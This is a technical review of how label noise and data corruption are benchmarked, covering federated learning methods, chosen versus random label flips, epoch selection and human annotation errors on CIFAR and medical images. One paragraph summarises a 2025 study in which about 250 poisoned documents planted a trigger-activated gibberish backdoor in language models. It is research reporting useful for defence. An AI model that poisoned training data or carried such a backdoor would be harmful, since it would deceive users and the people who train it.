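Simple methods did surprisingly well on human labels. When clients were similar, plain averaging scored highest on both CIFAR-10N (88.4%) and its 100-class counterpart (57.2%). FedELC was best on CIFAR-10N when the class mixes were very uneven, and in nine of the 12 synthetic CIFAR-10 settings. Jiang's own group developed FedELC, although the benchmark mostly uses the settings recommended in each method's original paper.

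Batch size can matter as much as the choice of method. In one test with symmetric flipping on CIFAR-10, plain averaging scored 79.5% with batches of 32 examples and 64.3% with batches of 128. It scored 1.6 points higher than FedELC with the small batches and 5.5 points lower with the large ones.

When all clients had the same noise rate and similar data, FNBench found the same order of learning as experiments on a single dataset, with accuracy rising early and falling later. When noise rates differed between clients, Jiang and colleagues no longer saw this pattern consistently. Methods that rely on a clean early phase may therefore be less effective in federated training. The benchmark did not include damaged inputs.

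### Random flips and chosen flips

All of these corruptions are applied without regard to how much each example affects the model. Someone who chooses which examples to corrupt can do more harm with the same number of changes. Suppose a training set has 1,000 cat pictures in ten groups of 100 near-identical ones, and a model learns the most frequent label in each group. If 102 random pictures get the label "dog", each group has about ten wrong labels and the model still gets every group right. If 51 pictures in each of two groups get that label instead, the model gets all 200 pictures in those groups wrong.

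According to *BadLabel* (2023), the earliest attacks using chosen flips date from 2010 and labelled harmless emails as spam. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, studied the support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on a minority of the training points, the support vectors. The effect of a wrong label therefore depends on the position of the point that carries it. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that Biggio and colleagues used both random and chosen flips, and that the chosen ones did harm even when the training method was meant to be robust. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, treated the choice of labels to flip as an optimisation problem with a limit on the number of flips.

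*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, a mid-2010s study posted online in 2022, compared deliberately chosen label flips with random ones. With 20% of the labels flipped, the four most effective strategies raised the error rate to almost 50%, about the rate expected from guessing between two classes, while random flips raised it to barely 30%. Each chosen flip therefore did roughly 1.7 times as much damage as a random one even if the error was zero before the attack, and twice as much if it was 10%. Two strategies that chose labels only by distance from the boundary did no better than random flips.

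These figures come from small two-class problems and should not be applied to modern networks. *BadLabel* extends deliberately chosen flips to deep networks with many classes, where the choice is harder. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) explains that random flipping requires only the training data, while choosing the flips requires access to the model and the training procedure. For deep networks, it is also unclear which flips are best. Federated learning makes choosing them easier because the server sends its current model to the clients. Peng and colleagues used this access in a second set of experiments, where the bad client gave each example the label to which the current model assigned the lowest probability. Plain averaging was still the best aggregation rule when every client had a single class.

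Instead of lowering accuracy, an attacker may want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors in language models of four sizes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of the models produce gibberish in response to a trigger, but 100 were not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. Random errors at that rate would have no measurable effect, so the noise rate, the main measure of severity in synthetic tests, is a poor guide to the harm from this kind of attack.

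Random corruption can still reveal weaknesses, because an attacker can also flip labels at random. A method that fails under random flips will therefore also fail against an attacker who controls the same share of the labels. Plain averaging fell to 47% on CIFAR-10, and an attacker with half of the clients could do at least this much damage. ARFL's 70% in the same test might not hold against an attacker, because it depends on clients that report their true losses and do not cooperate. Accuracy on a clean test set would not reveal a backdoor, because none of the test examples contains the trigger.

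## How definitions and settings change which method wins

On CIFAR-10, single-label flipping lowered the accuracy of standard training more than label shuffling did in Capstick and colleagues' LAP experiments, but Li and colleagues found the opposite for plain averaging in their ARFL experiments. Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by about ten points in the LAP experiments and did not lower it in the ARFL experiments. The table gives the accuracy in per cent without any robust method.

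| Experiment | Clean | Label shuffling | Single-label flipping | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAP, 40% of sources corrupted | 67.9 | 57.5 | 51.8 | 57.5 |
| ARFL, 30% of clients corrupted | 73.6 | 61.2 | 65.0 | 73.8 |
| ARFL, 50% of clients corrupted | 73.6 | 47.0 | 51.8 | 73.6 |

The contradiction over flipping is weaker than the one over Gaussian noise. In the LAP experiments, the gap between shuffling and flipping is about six times its statistical uncertainty. In the ARFL experiments, the opposite gap is nearly three times its uncertainty with 30% of clients corrupted, but no larger than its uncertainty with 50%. Flipping was also milder than shuffling on FEMNIST, but results there varied by 10 to 23 points between seeds. Chance cannot explain the contradiction over Gaussian noise, because the spread between runs was at most 1.5 points.

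### Possible causes of the contradictions

The networks are an unlikely cause, since both have three convolutional layers followed by a layer of 64 units. The share of corrupted sources is also an unlikely cause, because it is 40% in the LAP tests, which lies between the 30% and 50% in the ARFL tests. Many other settings differ.

| Setting | LAP experiments | ARFL experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 10, with about 5,000 images each | 100, with about 500 images each |
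| False label in flipping | drawn from the batch | one random class per client |
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation 1 | N(0, 0.7) on pixels from 0 to 1, then rescaled |
| Combining the sources | one model trains on all of them in turn | the server averages 20 separately trained models |
| Passes over each image | 25 | about 2,000 |
| Data augmentation | none described | random shifts and flips |

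The figure of 2,000 passes comes from ARFL's training schedule. The server selects 20 of 100 clients in each of 2,000 rounds, so each client takes part about 400 times and trains for five epochs each time.

In both experiments, every example in a flipped batch has the same label, but the batch affects the shared model differently. In the LAP experiments, the batch changes the shared model directly, and later batches have to undo the damage. In the ARFL experiments, a flipped client trains its own copy for about 40 steps, and the server averages that copy with 19 others. The flipped clients mostly have different false labels, so their effects partly cancel in the average.

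Averaging would make flipping milder, but it does not explain why shuffling did more harm. The reason may be that a flipped client can reduce its loss to almost zero by raising the score of one class, after which its parameters hardly change. A client with shuffled labels has to memorise 500 separate images, which can damage the features the network uses to recognise pictures. It also has far more time to memorise them in 2,000 passes than in 25. Running plain averaging with LAP's settings would test this explanation, but neither paper does so.

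Noise strength is unlikely to explain why Gaussian noise did more harm in the LAP experiments than in ARFL's. The two signal-to-noise ratios were similar if the LAP pixels ran from 0 to 1, and Capstick and colleagues' noise was much milder than ARFL's if they standardised the pixels first. Federated training does not explain the difference either, because ARFL lost 9.8 points to Gaussian noise when Capstick and colleagues ran it.

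Rescaling is a more plausible cause. On the 0-to-1 scale, the noise in the LAP experiments raises the pixels' standard deviation from about 0.25 to about 1.03. Li and colleagues' noise raises it to about 0.88, but their rescaling then reduces it to about 0.15. Larger inputs tend to produce larger changes in a network's first layer, so the noisy pictures may have disturbed LAP's network much more. The longer training and the augmentation could also have helped ARFL's network.

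ARFL's other results suggest that its noise may have been milder than described. When half of the clients had wrong labels, ARFL gave them little weight and reached about 70%, a rough estimate of what the 50 clean clients can achieve alone. When half of the clients had noisy images, plain averaging reached 73.6%, the same as with 100 clean clients. The noisy images were apparently almost as useful as clean ones, which would be surprising at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.09.

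Neither paper establishes the cause of either contradiction, because neither changes these settings one at a time.

### One source per batch or several

Capstick and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with several sources in each batch. They left out ARFL because it requires single-source batches. The table compares accuracy under single-label flipping, with four of ten sources corrupted.

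| Method | One source per batch | Mixed batches | Gain under flipping | Gain on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 51.83 | 59.94 | +8.1 | +1.6 |
| IDPA | 49.58 | 61.02 | +11.4 | +6.7 |
| Co-teaching | 51.82 | 63.05 | +11.2 | +0.5 |
| LAP | 63.21 | 64.48 | +1.3 | +1.8 |

Co-teaching gains 11 points under flipping and LAP gains one, which contradicts Capstick and colleagues' statement that all methods improve by about the same amount. LAP's lead over standard training falls from 11.4 points to 4.5. Its lead over Co-teaching falls from 11.4 points to 1.4, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. IDPA and Co-teaching both move ahead of standard training, although IDPA's margin is too small to be reliable.

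Mixing sources within each batch weakens the effect of flipped labels on the model. If a model gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%, a batch labelled entirely "dog" raises the "dog" score by 0.9 per image on average. If instead 60% of the batch is clean and balanced, and the other 40% comes equally from four flipped sources, each with a different label, then each of those four labels makes up 16% of the batch (6% from the clean data and 10% from a flipped source). The average increase in its score is only 0.06. An epoch still contains just as many wrong labels, but most of their effect on the class scores cancels within each batch.

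With standard training, flipping is 5.6 points worse than shuffling when each batch comes from one source, but only 2.3 points worse when batches mix sources. Batch composition therefore probably accounts for part of the damage that flipping does in LAP's main comparison.

The main comparison also has ten repeats and reports "accuracy", while the mixed-batch comparison has five and reports "maximum test accuracy". If the main comparison's figure comes from the end of training, some of the gains come from reporting peak instead of final accuracy. The gains on clean data do not show how large this effect is with wrong labels, because accuracy then usually declines more late in training.

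LAP still has a clear lead under some corruptions in mixed batches. With random labels, it scores 66.5%, compared with 61.4% for Co-teaching, the next-best method. But with input replacement, it scores 64.9%, slightly below standard training (65.1%) and IDPA (65.9%).

### Unequal tuning

Most robust methods have settings that control how readily they treat data as unreliable. Capstick and colleagues tuned LAP under single-label flipping, the type of corruption where its lead on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is largest. They chose the general training settings, such as the learning rate, for standard training and then used the same settings for the other methods.

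Co-teaching discarded 20% of each batch, its default, although the share of corrupted sources ranged from 20% to 60%. Even if Co-teaching ranked every example correctly, discarding the worst 20% of a mixed batch with 40% corruption would leave 25% of the remaining examples corrupted. With 60% corruption, half of the remaining examples would be corrupted. Too low a discard rate cannot explain Co-teaching's poor result on CIFAR-100, where 20% of the sources were corrupted and the default was about right.

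Li and colleagues tuned the common training settings on ARFL and used the same values for the other methods. They gave ARFL separate values of λ for clean and corrupted data, and compared values of λ by the accuracy they produced on the clean test set.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization*, measured how much such settings can matter. They trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with random labels at a noise rate of 60%. One method, ELR, adds a penalty that keeps a model close to its own earlier predictions. Its accuracy was 75.9% with a penalty weight of 5, 46.4% with a weight of 7, and 1.0% with a weight of 10, which is chance for 100 classes. Training without the penalty gave 41.1%.

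The best settings also depend on the corruption. DivideMix, another method in the test, uses loss to separate probably clean examples from probably mislabelled ones, and treats the second group as unlabelled. It also trains on blends of pairs of images, with a setting that controls the strength of the blending. DivideMix did best with the lowest value tested under random labels (80.9%, compared with 78.0% for the highest) and with the highest under 40% class flipping (66.6%, compared with 60.3% for the lowest).

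Zhang and colleagues use these results to promote their own method, IDO, which needs no such tuning. In their main comparison under 60% random labels, IDO beats DivideMix 81.4% to 80.7%. That lead disappeared when they tuned DivideMix's threshold for separating the two groups, which brought DivideMix to 81.1%, compared with 81.0% for IDO in that test. Under class flipping, IDO stayed about ten points ahead whichever setting they changed, so tuning is less likely to explain its lead there.

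### When to read the accuracy

Capstick and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs on ImageNet with half of the sources corrupted. The table gives top-five accuracy in per cent.

| Accuracy reported | Standard training | LAP | LAP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best epoch | 68.05 | 70.61 | 2.6 |
| Average of the last ten epochs | 42.96 | 66.26 | 23.3 |

Both rows come from the same experiment. LAP improves performance modestly if researchers can stop training at the best epoch, and prevents performance from collapsing if they train to the end. Capstick and colleagues report results from the best epoch in most of their tables to be fair to standard training.

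Finding the best epoch in this way requires clean test labels, which someone with unreliable data may not have. Training accuracy is no substitute, because it keeps rising as a network memorises wrong labels. A held-out validation set with noisy labels can work better, since a network cannot memorise labels it never trains on. Suppose that a model's accuracy on clean labels is a, the noise is symmetric flipping at rate r, and there are K classes. If the flips are unrelated to the model's mistakes, its expected accuracy on the noisy labels is:

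(1 − r)a + r(1 − a)/(K − 1)

If 40% of the validation labels in a ten-class task are flipped at random to other classes, a model with 80% clean accuracy scores about 49%, and a model with 90% scores about 54%. The better model still scores higher, but the difference shrinks from 10 points to 5.6, so choosing between them reliably requires a larger validation set.

Accuracy on a noisy validation set can peak at the right epoch for each method and still rank the methods wrongly. In the ImageNet experiment, accuracy peaked at the same epoch on the noisy validation set as on the clean test set, but standard training beat LAP only on the noisy set. Capstick and colleagues attribute this reversal to the wrong validation labels. However, no method can predict random labels on held-out pictures, so they should lower both methods' scores by a similar proportion. The validation set also contained noisy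 pictures with correct labels, and LAP may have done worse on those because it had given less weight to the sources with noisy pictures.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports all three readings for each method. The table shows its accuracy figures for plain training and Co-teaching at a 50% noise rate on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images with nine tissue types.

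| Epoch used | Symmetric noise, plain | Symmetric noise, Co-teaching | Instance-dependent noise, plain | Instance-dependent noise, Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the test set | 93.8 | 92.8 | 76.6 | 91.9 |
| Best on noisy validation data | 93.0 | 87.7 | 76.3 | 89.6 |
| Average of the last epochs | 52.3 | 82.8 | 56.5 | 86.5 |

Under symmetric noise, plain training is slightly ahead of Co-teaching at the best epoch but 30 points behind at the end of training. Plain training also leads by five points when noisy validation data is used to choose the epoch, but this lead is less certain because Co-teaching's result varied by five points over only three seeds. Under instance-dependent noise, Co-teaching wins by all three measures, so a robust method can still help when training is stopped early.

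The true share of wrong labels under symmetric noise is unclear because Ma and colleagues' description doesn't match their formula. In the description, a redrawn label can be the true one, which would make 44% of the labels wrong, but the formula implies 50%.

Zhang and colleagues choose an epoch without validation labels in the first stage of IDO, using a rule called "label wave". The rule counts how many predictions change from one epoch to the next and keeps the model from the first epoch at which this count reaches a low point before rising again. The paper reports every method's final accuracy at the last epoch, which disadvantages methods that would benefit from early stopping.

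### Number of sources, network size and type of corruption

Capstick and colleagues suggest that a higher leniency would increase LAP's small benefit at low noise rates, but they kept this setting fixed to save computing time.

They also tested LAP with different numbers of sources, corrupting 40% of them each time. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 with mixed batches.

| Corruption | Standard training | LAP, 10 sources | LAP, 1,250 sources | LAP, 50,000 sources |
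|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 60.9 | 66.5 | 66.2 | 66.5 |
| Single-label flipping | 59.9 | 64.5 | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| Added noise | 59.9 | 63.6 | 59.5 | 60.6 |
| Input replacement | 65.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 65.1 |

LAP may perform worse under added noise when sources are small, because a noisy image raises the loss less consistently than a wrong label does. LAP may then need many images from a source to detect the corruption.

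The results for 50,000 sources are hard to reconcile with the description of LAP. Each of these sources has one image, which the network sees once per epoch. If LAP updates a source's counter only when the source appears in a batch, the counter cannot exceed 25 after 25 epochs, and the default formula still gives the source at least 98% of its full weight. LAP should therefore behave almost like standard training, yet it scores more than five points higher than standard training under random labels and flipping. The code may update the counters more often, or the experiment may have used different settings.

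A method's performance can also depend on the size of the network. Capstick and colleagues found that RRL was unexpectedly inaccurate with the small network from their main comparison, so they tested it with a larger one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with 60% random labels, a robust loss called SCE trailed IDO by 26 points with a pretrained ResNet-50, but by only four with a larger and stronger pretrained vision transformer.

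Changing only the corruption can reverse the ranking of two methods. With the ResNet-50, DivideMix beat ELR 80.7% to 73.9% under 60% random labels, but ELR beat DivideMix 75.6% to 66.6% under 40% class flipping.

### Training on the clean sources alone

When four of ten CIFAR-10 sources are bad, only 30,000 of the 50,000 images are clean. Accuracy would probably fall even if the bad sources were absent, because the model would have fewer examples. To separate this loss from the harm that bad examples do, an experimenter can train a control network on the six clean sources alone. The total drop then has two parts:

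- accuracy with ten clean sources minus accuracy with the six clean sources: the cost of losing data
- accuracy with the six clean sources minus accuracy with all ten after corruption: the harm from the bad sources

If the second difference is negative, the bad sources helped.

Neither Capstick and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report the accuracy of this control. Li and colleagues do show that ARFL's client weights are similar to those of plain averaging over the clean clients, so ARFL's accuracy can serve as a rough substitute. With half of the clients' labels shuffled, plain averaging falls from 73.6% to 47.0%, while ARFL scores 69.7%. By this estimate, about four points of the drop come from losing data and about 23 from the wrong labels.

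A similar estimate for the LAP experiments suggests that different corruptions do harm in different ways. With mixed batches, LAP scores 66.5% under random labels. If that is close to the score from training on the six clean sources alone, standard training loses about three points because it has less clean data. Random labels then lower its score by another 5.6 points, but input replacement lowers it by only 1.4. A robust method can recover little when noise has replaced the pictures, which would explain why LAP does not help there. These estimates are rough because LAP also trains on the bad sources during the early epochs.

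### A plan for comparing two methods

The following plan compares a source-weighting method with a small-loss method on CIFAR-10, using standard training as the baseline.

1. Divide the training images at random into ten sources and corrupt four of them. Use noise rates of 50% and 100%, because testing only fully corrupted sources favours source weighting. Include a condition with no corruption.
2. Apply six operations: random labels, class flipping, single-label flipping with one label per source, single-label flipping with a new label for every 128 images, added Gaussian noise and input replacement. The two versions of single-label flipping test whether the definition explains the disagreement between the LAP and ARFL results. Label shuffling can be left out to save time, because standard training scored almost exactly the same under shuffling as under random labels in LAP's main CIFAR-10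 comparison.
3. Corrupt the data once, before training, and give every method the same copy. Publish the pixel scale, the standard deviation of the noise and any rescaling, since these may explain why Gaussian noise was harmful in one paper and harmless in the other.
4. Mix the sources within each batch. With one source per batch, Co-teaching lost 11 points under flipping. If the intended use is federated, compare the methods in a federated simulation instead.
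5. Hold out a tenth of every source, including its corrupted examples, for validation. Try 20 settings for each method, including standard training, and keep the setting with the best average validation score over all the conditions. Using one setting throughout avoids ARFL's advantage of separate values for clean and corrupted data, and tuning on all the corruptions avoids favouring one of them, as LAP's tuning did.
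6. Train a control network on the six clean sources alone. A method that matches its score has avoided nearly all the harm from the bad sources, and a method that exceeds it has learned something useful from them.
7. Measure accuracy on the clean test set at the epoch with the best validation score, and treat this as the main result. Also report the best epoch and the average of the last ten, because LAP's lead on ImageNet was 2.6 points on one of these measures and 23.3 on the other. Do not rank the methods by their validation scores, which gave the wrong order in that experiment.
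8. Repeat everything ten times, using the same ten random divisions for all methods. If single runs vary by 2.4 points, as standard training did under flipping, the difference between two ten-run averages has an uncertainty of about 1.1 points. A lead of less than about two points should then count as a tie.

There are 13 conditions, so the final comparison takes 390 runs for the three methods, plus ten for the control. Tuning takes another 780 runs. LAP's main comparison took about 1,050 runs and roughly two days on one A100 graphics processor. At the same speed, the whole plan would take a little over two days.

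## Synthetic corruption compared with real annotation errors

A method that performs best in a careful comparison on synthetic corruption can still fail on the errors people make. Unlike the standard label corruptions, human errors tend to occur on pictures that are hard to identify, and the wrong label is usually that of something similar.

### Human labels for CIFAR

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the training pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 picture, and one labelled each CIFAR-100 picture. The resulting datasets, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, let researchers check every human label against the original.

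| Label set | Label used for each picture | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | majority vote, or a random choice if all three differ | 9.03% |
| CIFAR-10N, random 1, 2 and 3 | one worker's answer | 17.23%, 18.12%, 17.64% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | a wrong answer wherever any worker gave one | 40.21% |
| CIFAR-100N, fine | one worker's answer, 100 classes | 40.20% |
| CIFAR-100N, coarse | the same answer, 20 groups of classes | 25.60% |

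The "worst" set is partly artificial, because no labelling project would choose wrong answers on purpose.

These rates imply that workers often make errors on the same pictures or in the same classes. If every worker had an independent 17.7% chance of an error on every picture, at least two of the three would be wrong on about 8.3% of pictures. A majority vote can fail only on those pictures, so its error rate could not exceed 8.3%, but the measured rate is 9.03%.

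In many of the errors, workers confused similar classes. They confused trucks with automobiles in roughly 25–30% of cases, and when they mislabelled an animal, they usually chose another animal. In CIFAR-100N, they confused snakes with worms about 20% of the time. They also favoured some labels, using "man" at least 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times, although each class has 500 pictures.

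Some of these errors are debatable. Several CIFAR-100 pictures of a man holding a flatfish are officially labeled "flatfish", but workers tended to answer "man".

### One transition matrix, three sets of errors

Class-dependent noise satisfies this condition:

P(recorded label | input, true class) = P(recorded label | true class)

Label noise is instance-dependent if the probability of a given label error depends on the input as well as the true class. A transition matrix contains only the average probabilities for each class, so it cannot show which inputs within a class are more likely to be mislabeled.

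For example, suppose a training set has 100 cats and 100 dogs. The cats are 60 clear tabbies, 20 clear white cats and 20 blurry animals. Ten of the dogs are blurry and look just like the blurry cats. Twenty cats get the label "dog", and all the dogs keep their labels. The matrix is the same whichever 20 cats are mislabeled, with a cat keeping its label with probability 0.8 and a dog always keeping its label. The table shows the results for a model that learns the most frequent label for each kind of picture.

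| Position of the 20 errors | Answer for white cats | Answer for blurry animals | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | cat | cat | 95% | 95% |
| Spread evenly over the cats | cat | cat | 95% | 85% |
| All on blurry cats | cat | dog | 90% | 100% |
| All on white cats | dog | cat | 85% | 95% |

Errors on ambiguous pictures do more harm here than evenly spread errors, but less than errors on clear pictures. The model already made mistakes on the pictures of blurry animals, so it had less accuracy to lose on them.

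The last column shows that the model with the errors on blurry cats fits its recorded labels perfectly, so it would wrongly rank first on a validation set with the same errors. Small-loss selection would also fail, because the wrong labels have a loss of zero. With evenly spread errors, a wrong label on a clear cat has a loss of 1.6, compared with 0.2 for a correct one. Loss correction with a single matrix would apply a 20% error rate to both the tabbies, which have no errors, and the blurry cats, which are all mislabelled.

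To test whether human labeling errors depend on the picture, Wei and colleagues used a network's internal features to divide each CIFAR-10 class into five groups of similar pictures, then compared the groups' error patterns. They did the same for synthetic errors generated with the same transition matrix as the human ones. The human error patterns differed clearly between groups, while the synthetic patterns were nearly the same in all five. A statistical test of the difference between human and synthetic noise gave a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶.

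### Where errors do the most damage

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, studied the position of errors mathematically. They first generalised the thresholds for symmetric and class flipping. If a fraction r of a class's labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over s other classes, the true label stays the most frequent as long as r < s/(s + 1). The limit is 50% for one wrong class, 67% for two and 83% for five, however many classes the dataset has.

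These limits don't apply when errors depend on the input. Oyen and colleagues show that errors do the most harm when they give the next most likely label to the examples that belong most clearly to their class. The white cats above are an example. In a test with artificial points in ten classes, such errors significantly lowered a small network's accuracy at noise rates of only 10% and 20%. Human errors mostly fall near the boundaries between classes, so this worst case describes an attack or a systematic fault better than it describes human error.

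Oyen and colleagues also tested four robust methods on CIFAR-10. They used a code computed from each picture's pixels to find classes that look alike. With class-dependent noise, every picture in a class was equally likely to be mislabelled, while with input-dependent noise the likelihood depended on how close the picture's code was to other classes. The table gives percentage accuracy for CleanLab, which removes examples with suspect labels before training, and MixUp, which trains on blends of pairs of pictures.

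| Noise rate and number of wrong classes | CleanLab, class-dependent | CleanLab, input-dependent | MixUp, class-dependent | MixUp, input-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, one | 83.4 | 82.5 | 77.8 | 76.1 |
| 40%, five | 86.7 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| 60%, one | 21.7 | 32.1 | 12.3 | 41.8 |
| 60%, five | 81.7 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 60.2 |

Input-dependent noise does more harm than class-dependent noise in three of the four rows. The exception is 60% noise with one wrong class, where class-dependent noise makes a wrong label the most frequent one for every kind of picture. Input-dependent noise leaves some kinds of picture with mostly correct labels, so the model can still learn those.

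### An early comparison of noise types

Algan and Ulusoy (2020), in *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning*, compared four kinds of synthetic label noise. Uniform noise is symmetric flipping. Class-dependent noise follows the mistakes of a trained network, so similar classes swap labels more often. Locally concentrated noise corrupts whole clusters of similar images. To create feature-dependent noise, they trained a second network partly on the first network's probabilities, found the images it was least certain about, and relabeled them with the class they resembled.

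The table gives accuracy on Fashion-MNIST in per cent. The first four rows use a clean test set. The last two use a validation set with the same kind of noise as the training set.

| Noise | 15% | 35% | 55% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 90 | 89 | 87 | 81 |
| Class-dependent | 90 | 89 | 80 | 21 |
| Locally concentrated | 90 | 83 | 68 | 35 |
| Feature-dependent | 84 | 76 | 57 | 43 |
| Uniform, noisy validation | 77 | 58 | 39 | 22 |
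| Feature-dependent, noisy validation | 95 | 83 | 76 | 65 |

At noise rates up to 55%, feature-dependent noise does the most harm, yet accuracy on the noisy validation set stays high, so anyone without clean labels would miss much of the damage. At 75%, class-dependent noise does more harm, as it does in Oyen and colleagues' results at 60% with one wrong class.

More data did not help against feature-dependent noise. At a noise rate of 35%, using the full training set instead of a tenth of it raised accuracy from 82% to 89% under uniform noise, but under feature-dependent noise accuracy fell from 77% to 76%. Additional examples average out evenly spread errors, but not errors that always fall on the same kind of picture.

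The benefit of a robust method also depended on the type of noise. On CIFAR-100 at 35% noise, Co-teaching beat standard training by 5 points under uniform noise, 17 under feature-dependent noise and 26 under locally concentrated noise. D2L, which monitors the network for signs of overfitting, beat standard training by 7 points under uniform noise but was 10 points worse under feature-dependent noise. Since a network selected the feature-dependent errors, they may be harder for other networks than human errors would be.

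### Medical images with synthetic and real errors

Ma and colleagues tested ten robust methods on medical images in their December 2025 benchmark. To create instance-dependent noise, they trained a classifier on clean images, removed the true class from its output and drew the wrong label from the remaining probabilities. Only the choice of wrong label depended on the image. They chose each image's chance of an error at random, around the overall noise rate, so an ambiguous image was no more likely to get a wrong label than a clear one.

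The table shows percentage accuracy on the PathMNIST tissue images. SCE is the robust loss from the tuning comparison, and DivideMix treats examples with suspect labels as unlabelled.

| Method and epoch | Symmetric, 20% | Symmetric, 50% | Symmetric, 90% | Instance-dependent, 20% | Instance-dependent, 50% | Instance-dependent, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, best epoch | 94.4 | 93.8 | 13.4 | 93.3 | 76.6 | 20.8 |
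| Standard training, last epochs | 84.0 | 52.3 | 10.2 | 86.0 | 56.5 | 15.1 |
| SCE, best epoch | 94.9 | 94.6 | 11.2 | 95.1 | 90.4 | 16.4 |
| DivideMix, best epoch | 95.8 | 95.3 | 12.5 | 96.1 | 92.3 | 16.0 |

Symmetric and instance-dependent noise are about equally hard at 20%. At 50%, instance-dependent noise lowers the best-epoch accuracy of standard training by 17 points more than symmetric noise does. This is likely because the wrong labels for a given image mostly come from one similar class, which then appears almost as often as the true one, while symmetric noise spreads them across the other eight classes. At 90%, every method fails. This is expected for symmetric noise, since its limit with nine classes is 89%.

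In the last epochs, standard training is slightly more accurate under instance-dependent noise at every noise rate, so the type of noise that looks easier depends on when researchers measure accuracy.

Rare classes cause a separate problem. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin images with one dominant class, standard training reached 80.6% with 20% instance-dependent noise, compared with 74.4% for Co-teaching and 75.0% for DivideMix. Early in training, Co-teaching discarded all the correctly labelled images of two rare classes because their loss was high. Both methods can still beat standard training on imbalanced data, however. Ma and colleagues also made a version of PathMNIST whose largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest. With 20% noise, Co-teaching reached 90.3% and DivideMix 93.3%, compared with 88.2% for standard training, although Co-teaching did worse than standard training on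 the rare classes.

The benchmark also includes three datasets with real annotation errors. DRTiD has only 1,600 training photographs of retinas, labelled by community health workers, with expert consensus as the ground truth. Kaggle DR+ is a larger retinal collection that ophthalmologists relabelled. CheXpert contains chest X-rays with labels that software extracted from radiology reports. The table gives best-epoch accuracy in per cent.

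| Method | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 61.5 | 70.7 | 43.1 |
| SCE | 58.9 | 66.1 | 49.0 |
| Co-teaching | 48.2 | 62.9 | 37.2 |
| DivideMix | 53.6 | 67.4 | 33.6 |

None of the ten methods beats standard training on either retinal dataset by this measure. At the end of training, however, SCE scores 56.0% on DRTiD, compared with 46.4% for standard training. Ma and colleagues write that SCE is the only method to beat standard training in this comparison, but their table shows that three others also do, by small margins.

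These results do not show that robust methods generally fail on human errors. The datasets are also imbalanced, and DRTiD is very small. Ma and colleagues report no models trained on corrected labels, so it is unclear how much the errors reduced accuracy.

### Labels from damaged pictures

Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, use damaged pictures to produce wrong labels. For CIFAR-10, the procedure is:

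1. Damage all the pictures with one of 15 corruptions, such as Gaussian noise, blur, snow or reduced contrast, at one of three strengths.
2. Show the damaged pictures to four classifiers with different designs.
3. For each picture, choose one of the four at random and record its answer as the label.
4. Train a new network on these labels, with either the damaged or the original pictures, and test it on clean data.

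Forty-five settings use CIFAR-10, with 8% to 75% of the labels wrong. Another 30 use handwritten digits and 15 use Adult, a table of census records, but all the training experiments use CIFAR-10.

Islam and colleagues compare their labels with an earlier benchmark in which deliberately imperfect classifiers label undamaged pictures. At error rates of about 10% and 20%, the two sources of error give similar results, and Co-teaching beats standard training on both. The table shows the results at higher error rates, in per cent, when the new network trains on the original pictures.

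| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Standard training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect classifiers | 47.8 | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Reduced contrast | 47.3 | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 49.2 | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
| Pixelation | 58.2 | 46.5 | 27.1 | 37.0 |

The error rate is only 1.4 points higher with the Gaussian noise than with the imperfect classifiers, but accuracy falls by 2.7 points for standard training and 20.9 points for Co-teaching.

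Islam and colleagues suggest that a wrong label can seem to fit a damaged picture and so have a low loss. This cannot be the main reason under Gaussian noise, because Co-teaching scored almost the same with original pictures (44.9%) as with damaged ones (44.7%). It may contribute under reduced contrast, where damaged pictures lowered Co-teaching's score from 42.8% to 22.1%.

Their other explanation, that severe damage leads the classifiers to give many different pictures the same label, fits better. Under Gaussian noise, the share of "frog" labels rises by 22 percentage points to about 32%, and only 24% of those labels are correct. A network that has so far learned only how often each label occurs has a loss of 1.1 on "frog" labels and about 2.6 on the others. Small-loss selection at that stage would therefore keep mostly "frog" labels, most of them wrong. With the imperfect classifiers,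 the class whose share grows most gains only eight percentage points.

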